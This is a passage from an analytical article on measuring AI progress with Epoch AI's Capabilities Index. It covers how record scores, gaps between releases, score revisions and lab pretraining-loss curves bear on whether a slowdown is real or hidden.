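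| Daily interpolation | Becomes a steady climb | No extra weight | Impossible to fill until the next record |

### How Epoch AI tested the curves

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each prepared dataset, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by *expanding-window cross-validation*. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions of later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curve and measured the errors again, continuing to the end of the data.

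The measure of error was

root mean square error = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

Epoch AI calculated this for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month figure in advance as its main measure because a longer horizon would have left too little data to check the predictions.

A simplified example uses only the records since o1-mini, with scores from September 2026. A straight line through the seven records up to GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, rises by 12.7 points a year. Four more records followed within six months.

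| Model | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 155.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.8 | 156.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.8 | 158.6 | 1.8 |

The root mean square error is 1.1 points. Cross-validation repeats this from many starting points, so a curve can't win through one fortunate forecast.

Irregular releases can distort the test of a trend as well as its fit. If each release contributes one error, months with many releases count for more than months with few. Epoch AI therefore also interpolated daily values between releases and used them to calculate the errors for record-setters and named releases.

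Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few data points. It left out one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Another curve joined the set of best curves if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of reruns. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The main conclusions, including the acceleration that came with reasoning models, held under all four preparations. This is good evidence that release frequency alone didn't produce the acceleration. It is weaker evidence about open gaps, because the latest record was only six weeks old when the report came out on 16 April. The carried-forward series therefore ended in a short flat stretch, which could hardly affect a fit covering several years.

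### The open gap in the summer of 2026

A much longer open gap appeared that summer. GPT-5.5 Pro had raised the record to 161.7 on 23 April, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 on 9 June. The data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September contain no higher score. In the 126 days from 23 April to 27 August, the record rose by 0.77 points. That is a rate of 2.2 points a year, less than a sixth of the long-run rate of 14.

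The next table gives least-squares slopes for the same data under three of the preparations, in points a year.

| Preparation | September 2024 to 9 June 2026 | September 2024 to 27 August 2026 | 23 April to 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters only | 14.2 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Daily maximum | 14.7 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Daily interpolation | 13.9 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

Over nearly two years of data, how the scores are prepared changes the slope by less than one point a year. The daily maximum gives the steepest line because it carries o1-mini's score forward for 96 days, until o1 raised the record by six points in December 2024. This makes the start of the series lower than interpolation does.

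Over four months, the choice matters much more. Only two models set records, and a line through their scores rises by 6 points a year. A line fitted to the daily maximum, which includes the flat weeks after 9 June, rises by 3.1 points a year. This differs from the simple figure of 2.2 because a least-squares fit uses every day, not only the first and last. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the rate of progress, because the rise of 0.77 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

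A trend fitted to named releases can depend heavily on one decision about what counts as a minor variant. OpenAI and Anthropic released five main models in those months: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A line through their scores rises by 13 points a year, close to the long-run trend. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro lowers the slope to 2.5 points a year, which would look like a near-stall.

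The steeper figure compares more similar models, because Epoch AI's data contain no Pro version of GPT-5.6. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points above the standard versions. A GPT-5.6 Pro with a lead in that range would have scored between 162.8 and 164.1 and set a record on 9 July. So part of the flat stretch may be due to which variants OpenAI offered and Epoch AI scored.

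Carrying the record forward is also a problem when a model is withdrawn. The technology site tbreak reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June after a US government order and restored access on 1 July. During the interruption, GPT-5.5 Pro was the highest-scoring model available. The record stayed at 162.5, but a series tracking the best available score each day would have dropped by 0.8 points and then recovered.

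### Setting limits on the slope

An analyst can account for an open gap without knowing the next score. Statisticians treat an unfinished wait as *censored*. On 27 August, the gap since Claude Fable 5 was at least 79 days, but its final length was still unknown. Two assumptions about the next record can put rough limits on the trend's slope.

The low case assumes that a new model arrives on 27 August and only equals the standing record of 162.5. Adding that point to the 13 record-setters lowers their slope from 14.2 to 13.6 points a year. The high case assumes that the new model lands on the old trend line, at 165.0, which leaves the slope at 14.2, though it could also land above the line. So even if research had stopped on 9 June, the long-run estimate could have dropped by only about 0.5 points a year.

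This is reassuring about the long-run average, but it also makes that average a poor way to detect a recent stall. In the low case, the record would have had to stay at 162.5 for about eight months, until early February 2027, before the slope fell to 12 points a year. Detecting a recent stall requires a short period of data, in which each score matters much more.

### What the prediction interval covers

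Epoch AI's trend line reached 165.0 on 27 August, 2.5 points above the standing record. The record was within the 90% interval around the line (161.7 to 170.5), which might suggest that the summer was compatible with the trend.

But the interval is a forecast for the next record-setting model. If that model came out on 27 August, its score should fall in the range with 90% probability. Epoch AI built the interval by refitting the line to each of 500 resampled datasets and then allowing for the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line. Neither step accounts for how long a record stands.

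On most days, the record score was set some time ago. Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 points above the trend line when it came out, but the line rose by 3.1 points over the next 79 days, which left the record 2.5 points below it. That shortfall is not evidence about research beyond the length of the wait.

The interval is also unsuited to this purpose because its lower end includes scores too low to set a record, such as 161.7 on 27 August. Excluding such scores would raise the lower end to at least 162.5, and the standing record could then never fall below it. With the published interval, a complete halt in June would not have put the record outside the range until about 17 September, after 100 days. A better test is the chance of waiting that long for a new record, given the contenders that came out.

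### How the flat stretch ended

The wait ended on 1 September, the day Epoch AI downloaded its data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available that Tuesday, and an announcement from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud service, has the same date. A Chinese news report gave 2 September, perhaps because of the time difference. With the US date, the gap between records is 84 days instead of 85.

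GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Epoch AI's old line was at 165.2 and 165.3 on those dates, so Lee's scores were slightly below it for Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and slightly above it for Astra (166).

From Claude Fable 5 to Astra, the record rose by 3.5 points in 86 days, or 15 points a year. That may be slightly too high, because Lee's scores may be about a point higher than the older data. If so, the true rise was about 2.6 points, or 11 points a year. Either rate is much closer to the old trend than to a stall. Adding both September models to the 13 earlier record-setters gives a slope of 14.1 points a year, almost the same as in June.

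In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, Stewart (2026) wrote on 8 October that the index's upward trend "continues unabated". A month later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The September line, extended to 9 November, predicts 167.9, with a 90% interval that ends at 173.9, so the new model seems to lie just outside the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also found that it scored above the pre-Astra trend, but cautioned that it was only one data point. The scale had also shifted since September, which is a further problem for the comparison with the September line.

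### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, gave it 169. Both scores are for the same model but come from different data vintages.

Epoch AI's change of statistical method came too late to explain Astra's score of 169, because Epoch AI adopted the new method on 4 November, when Astra had already had that score for at least 12 days. Bogaart and colleagues add that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

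The most likely cause is new benchmark data, which can shift many scores at once because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. Claude Fable 5.1's score also rose between the two vintages, from 164 to 166. Since both scores rose, most of Astra's rise probably came from changes that affected the top of the scale, such as new benchmarks or new results on existing ones. The rest could come from additional tests of Astra. The published totals don't show how much each contributed, and rounding makes each rise uncertain by up to a point.

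The set of benchmarks has changed between versions of the index. Epoch AI gives 41 benchmarks in one version of its documentation, while its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59, with scores for 264 models. The fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 could also change, since Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that new models and benchmarks may lead it to revisit them.

Scores near the top of the scale may be especially easy to move, because the best models have nearly perfect results on many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. In the formula behind the index, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite ability, so an analyst has to *clip* it, or replace it with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to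 how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement number affects the new version of the index.

The formula shows why. Solving it for ability gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where p is the model's score on the benchmark. ARC-AGI has a slope, a, of about 0.2. On a benchmark that steep, a score of 99% puts the model about 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it about 35 points above. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is worth 12 points of ability. Results on other benchmarks greatly reduce the effect on the final score, but they reduce it less when the model is near the ceiling on those as well.

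Revisions of this size can distort a trend that combines scores from different days. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 shortly after its release in April, but its score in the September data is 161.7. Comparing the first figure with Astra's October score would show a gain of 10 points in 133 days, or 27 points a year. With the September score for GPT-5.5 Pro and Lee's score for Astra, the gain is 4.3 points, or 12 a year. More than half of the apparent progress would therefore come from the revisions.

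The published scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra all later rose. If scores generally rise after publication, any chart will understate its newest models, and progress will seem to slow at the right-hand edge. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially since one refit can change several models' scores at once. But the possibility is another reason not to read much into the last few months of a chart.

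It also changes the result for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores of Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose by two or three points between September and October. If the newer scale inflates Claude Fable 5.2's score by the same amount, its score on the September scale would be 171 or 172. That is three or four points above the old line, which is still a strong result but well inside the interval.

### A fitting procedure

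A public trend can be fitted in six steps.

1. Download every score on the same day and record the date. When a new model arrives, download the whole dataset again instead of adding the new score to the old file.

2. Choose a rule for release dates before fitting anything. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so the rule has to specify which date counts. It also has to cover restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's table leaves out.

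3. Fit one line to the record-setters and another to the daily interpolated values, over a period with at least ten records. If the slopes differ by much, release frequency is probably affecting one of them. Use the daily maximum to describe what the public could see, but not as the only estimate of underlying progress.

4. End both fits at the latest record and report the open gap separately. Give its length in days, then calculate the slope for a new record that equals the old one and for one that returns to the trend.

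5. List the main models released during the gap and how far each fell short of the record. Treat close results as uncertain. Under the new ECI method, for example, Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both scored 169 in October.

6. Leave out each record in turn and refit the line, then repeat the fit with scores drawn from their uncertainty ranges. For the September data, leaving out o1-mini lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year, and leaving out Claude Fable 5 lowers it to 14.0. A conclusion that depends on one model should wait for the next release.

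## When is the slowdown real?

Careful fitting can limit how much an open gap affects a trend, but it can't show what caused the gap. Anyone can still suppose that the labs have better models they haven't released. They can take a high next record as evidence that the labs were hiding progress, and a low one as evidence that the labs are still hiding their best models. Because this explanation fits every outcome, it can't help tell whether a slowdown is real, and someone who relied on it could miss ten years of real stagnation.

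The explanation becomes testable once it includes an amount. If research continues at 14 points a year on the ECI while the public chart stays flat, the labs' lead over public models has to grow by these amounts:

| Length of the flat stretch | Growth in the hidden lead |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 7 points |
| 12 months | 14 points |
| 24 months | 28 points |

Hidden progress is a reasonable explanation for three months without improvement in released models, but it becomes far-fetched after two years. By then, the labs would be hiding a gain larger than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Every leading lab would also have to hold back its better models, even though any of them could win customers by releasing first.

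A slowdown can be real even if research hasn't become harder, because labs can also stop by choice, as OpenAI partly did in August 2026. If a chart goes flat because labs have stopped training better models, the slowdown is real, even if they could start again the next day.

### What would count against hidden progress

The most direct evidence of a real slowdown would be internal test scores that had also stopped rising. Outsiders rarely see these, but two kinds of public evidence can partly replace them.

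One sign of a real slowdown is a long pause at several labs at once. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic never went more than 125 days without beating its own best score, and Google never more than 166. If both exceeded those gaps at the same time and OpenAI was flat too, the stall could be merely apparent only if all three had a reason to hold back better models at once. An agreement or a government order could give them one, but outsiders would probably hear about it. The summer of 2026 fell far short of this standard, since the industry record stood for only 84 days.

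This check has to use each lab's own record. Labs that are catching up will reach the leader's level before they pass it, so a cluster of models at that level, like the one at GPT-4's level in early 2024, can look like a common barrier.

The other kind of evidence is a new flagship that scores well below the old trend. If a record on the trend line stood for six months and the next record was only two points higher, the new model would be five points below the line, just outside the 90% interval that Epoch AI drew for new records in August 2026. One such model could be a disappointment at one company. If the next flagship from every leading lab fell equally short, unreleased models could explain the shortfall only if the labs were holding back their best models while launching new ones.

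### A flat record inside OpenAI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released an internal measurement that covers about four years. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 *base models*, which are models as they stand after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The evaluator gives the model some text, notes the probability it assigned to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

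log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability, which is easier to interpret. The log-perplexities below are OpenAI's, as overfeed.news lists them.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
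| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The test text is OpenAI's own code. In an OpenAI discussion quoted by Lockwood, a speaker called the internal codebase the company's best test of this kind because it isn't public and models can't have memorised it.

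The line that Cotra and Denain fitted to the years before February 2026 falls by 0.022 a year, or 0.07 to 0.09 in total. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about as much as the whole line falls, so on average there was almost no further progress for nearly three years. Mowshowitz also reads the chart as showing little progress, with GPT-5.2 hardly better than GPT-4. The main exception in this reading is the larger GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's. If this is right, no released OpenAI model clearly beat GPT-4.5 on this measure for about 14 months.

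OpenAI's main models improved greatly during this time, gaining 27 points on the ECI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, or about 10 points a year. Pretraining had slowed, and someone who had seen the loss curve in the summer of 2025 could have concluded that OpenAI had no hidden progress and, mistakenly, that AI as a whole had stalled. A flat internal measurement is strong evidence of a general slowdown only if it measures what the finished models can do.

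### What METR's choices do to the curve

Cotra and Denain plotted each model at its release date, although its loss was fixed when pretraining ended. If OpenAI consistently released models three months after pretraining, the faster progress that appears in February 2026 would have reached its base models by November 2025, or by July 2025 if the lag was seven months, as it was for GPT-4. So OpenAI may have been training much better base models around the time critics concluded from GPT-5 that progress was ending.

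Plotting by release date also makes old pretraining look recent. OpenAI can build several products on one base model, and each adds a point at the same height. A row of such points shows that the company released nothing with a better base, but its researchers may not have tried to make one, or may have made one that the company didn't release.

The chart includes a newer internal model, but Cotra and Denain left it out of their fit. It has no release date, and Raschka describes the chart's dates as release or evaluation dates, so including it would have mixed the two. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a three-month lag before release corresponds to about 0.04, half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so an internal model without that lag would make the latest progress look too fast. Leaving it out is cautious when measuring an acceleration, but it would be unhelpful in a long flat stretch,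 because a fit that uses only released models gets no new data until the next release.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the fit. The two-line fit gives a factor of seven. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of about four to ten.

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

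Press reports in late 2024 about Orion, the model later released as GPT-4.5, suggested that the slowdown was real. Half a year later, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) said that scaling pretraining "appears to no longer work" and that companies were turning to reinforcement learning and better data. It also warned that a company could shift its focus in this way without outsiders clearly noticing.

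Raschka draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's chart, that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring. GPT-4.5 supports this view, because it was a larger model and its loss did fall. It also improved on GPT-4 by 5.8 ECI points a year, almost exactly the long-run rate for models without reasoning. Orion was disappointing compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it doesn't show that making models larger had stopped improving them.

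Both accounts can be right if the method still worked but OpenAI made little use of it. This is close to gw's account, in which two years of failed scaling ended when OpenAI put its saved-up research into Spud, released as GPT-5.5. gw adds that unused computing power had also built up, which allowed larger training runs to follow. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months, so there was time for one. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report.

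Some details fit less well. Mowshowitz dates the start of the improvement to GPT-5.3, which came out 11 weeks before GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 only equalled GPT-4.5's loss, two years of accumulated research had brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached, and the new lows came from later models. That would suggest the larger training runs contributed more than the research.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps to distinguish a problem at OpenAI from a general barrier. According to METR's reading, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable, but the shapes of the curves are still informative. If pretraining had run into a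 general barrier in 2023, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. The slowdown therefore looks real but largely specific to OpenAI, as gw's account predicts.

The next few models should show whether OpenAI is catching up or has moved to a faster pace that will last. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.15 in the three years and eight months between GPT-4's release and Astra's, or 0.04 a year. If the recent rate of 0.156 a year continues, a released model should reach 0.70 around April 2027. If progress falls back to the average, that will take until the spring of 2028. Reaching 0.70 early would be evidence that OpenAI is not just catching up, though another unusually large training run could also produce that result.

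### Is the loss curve reliable?

OpenAI switched to a new *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions the worry that its chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token contains slightly more text and is harder to predict. Log-perplexity would then rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicted the code as a whole just as well. This error could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

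The choice of test data is a more general problem. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a reason to take Ord's concern seriously. They trained small models on combinations of each year's public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. They used benchmark questions to compare the models because they judged that loss on a fixed dataset would be an unfair measure when the training data varied. OpenAI's training data has presumably changed over the years too.

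In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested whether the kind of text matters. He measured 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for their tokenizers. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed with the choice of text. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's private code may be a more unusual test than Ivanov's datasets.

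Ivanov's main result also shows how much a stall in pretraining would matter. He fitted each model's ECI score to its log-perplexity and release date:

ECI score = constant + b × log-perplexity + 6.9 × years

With pretraining loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. If the leading closed labs are similar, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a complete halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve the slope of a capability chart. Models would still gain more than three points in six months, so the halt alone would not explain a chart that stayed flat for longer.

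### Why did the ECI not speed up in 2026?

Since pretraining and ability are connected, the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss should have made its ECI scores rise faster, but they sped up only slightly. OpenAI's main models gained about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 and 14 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, far less than a sevenfold change. METR's combined measure, the METR Capability Index, has no matching break either.

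Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as many steps of reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and both indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models may have relied on lower loss and better use of long outputs in different proportions at different times.

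An invented example shows how two uneven sources can add up to a straight line.

| Year | Points from better pretraining | Points from better use of long outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Kaplan's evidence supports the first row. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the ECI and other measures but left the loss almost unchanged. Lorica likewise attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The second row is harder to support, because gains from long outputs would have had to slow down just as pretraining sped up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have moved staff and computing power from long outputs to pretraining.

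A benchmark that limits how a model can work might help test the idea. In WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be why the index based on WeirdML didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived. If METR's researchers are right, scores on such a test should depend more on pretraining, and OpenAI's scores should have risen unusually fast in 2026.

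It is also possible that the ECI is only now starting to reflect the better base models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, about five points above GPT-6 Astra's October score. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months, but the two Astra models came out about ten weeks apart. Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two scores, so this single fast gain is weak evidence.

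### What to check during a flat stretch

The length of the gap and the scores of new releases are public, but other evidence can arrive before the next record score. A result from an unreleased model, such as a proof, can show that a lab has a better model if current public models fail at the same task with similar resources. It doesn't show whether the lab's models are still improving. For example, a proof from the first month of a flat stretch is no evidence about progress in the sixth month. To show continued improvement, the lab would have to publish results from successive models on comparable problems.

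A real slowdown would be much harder to deny if loss, benchmark scores and time horizons all stopped improving at several labs at the same time. OpenAI's loss was flat from 2023 to 2025 while its benchmark scores rose, so only one source of progress had slowed. Flat scores on tests where the best models are already near the maximum are not evidence of a slowdown, because those scores stop rising whatever happens to research.

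Labs could settle most of the question by publishing, every quarter, their best internal model's score on a public index and the date of the test. At 14 points a year, a lab gains 3.5 points in a quarter, about as much as the uncertainty in one score, but a gain of seven points over two quarters should be visible. An independent evaluator would need to confirm that the lab had submitted its best model. METR's check of four companies' internal models in early 2026 came close to this. If a similar check at the end of a six-month flat stretch again found no significant lead, that would be strong evidence against hidden progress.

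Loss curves would be the next most useful disclosure, especially if labs gave the date each pretraining run ended and listed the products built on each base model. Raschka would also like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would show whether the flat years came from smaller training runs or from poorer returns on large ones. Mowshowitz wants Google and the other leading labs to publish their losses too, and thinks the figures needn't be comparable between companies at first, because how each lab's own models change over time matters most.

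Secrecy is the main obstacle. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The causes of a future slowdown are even more sensitive. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that METR wasn't confident and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A lab could reveal much less and still be informative by letting an evaluator publish only whether its best internal model is more than, say, five points ahead of its best public one. After six months without public progress, a "no" would mean that the internal model's lead had not grown by the seven points expected from steady hidden progress.
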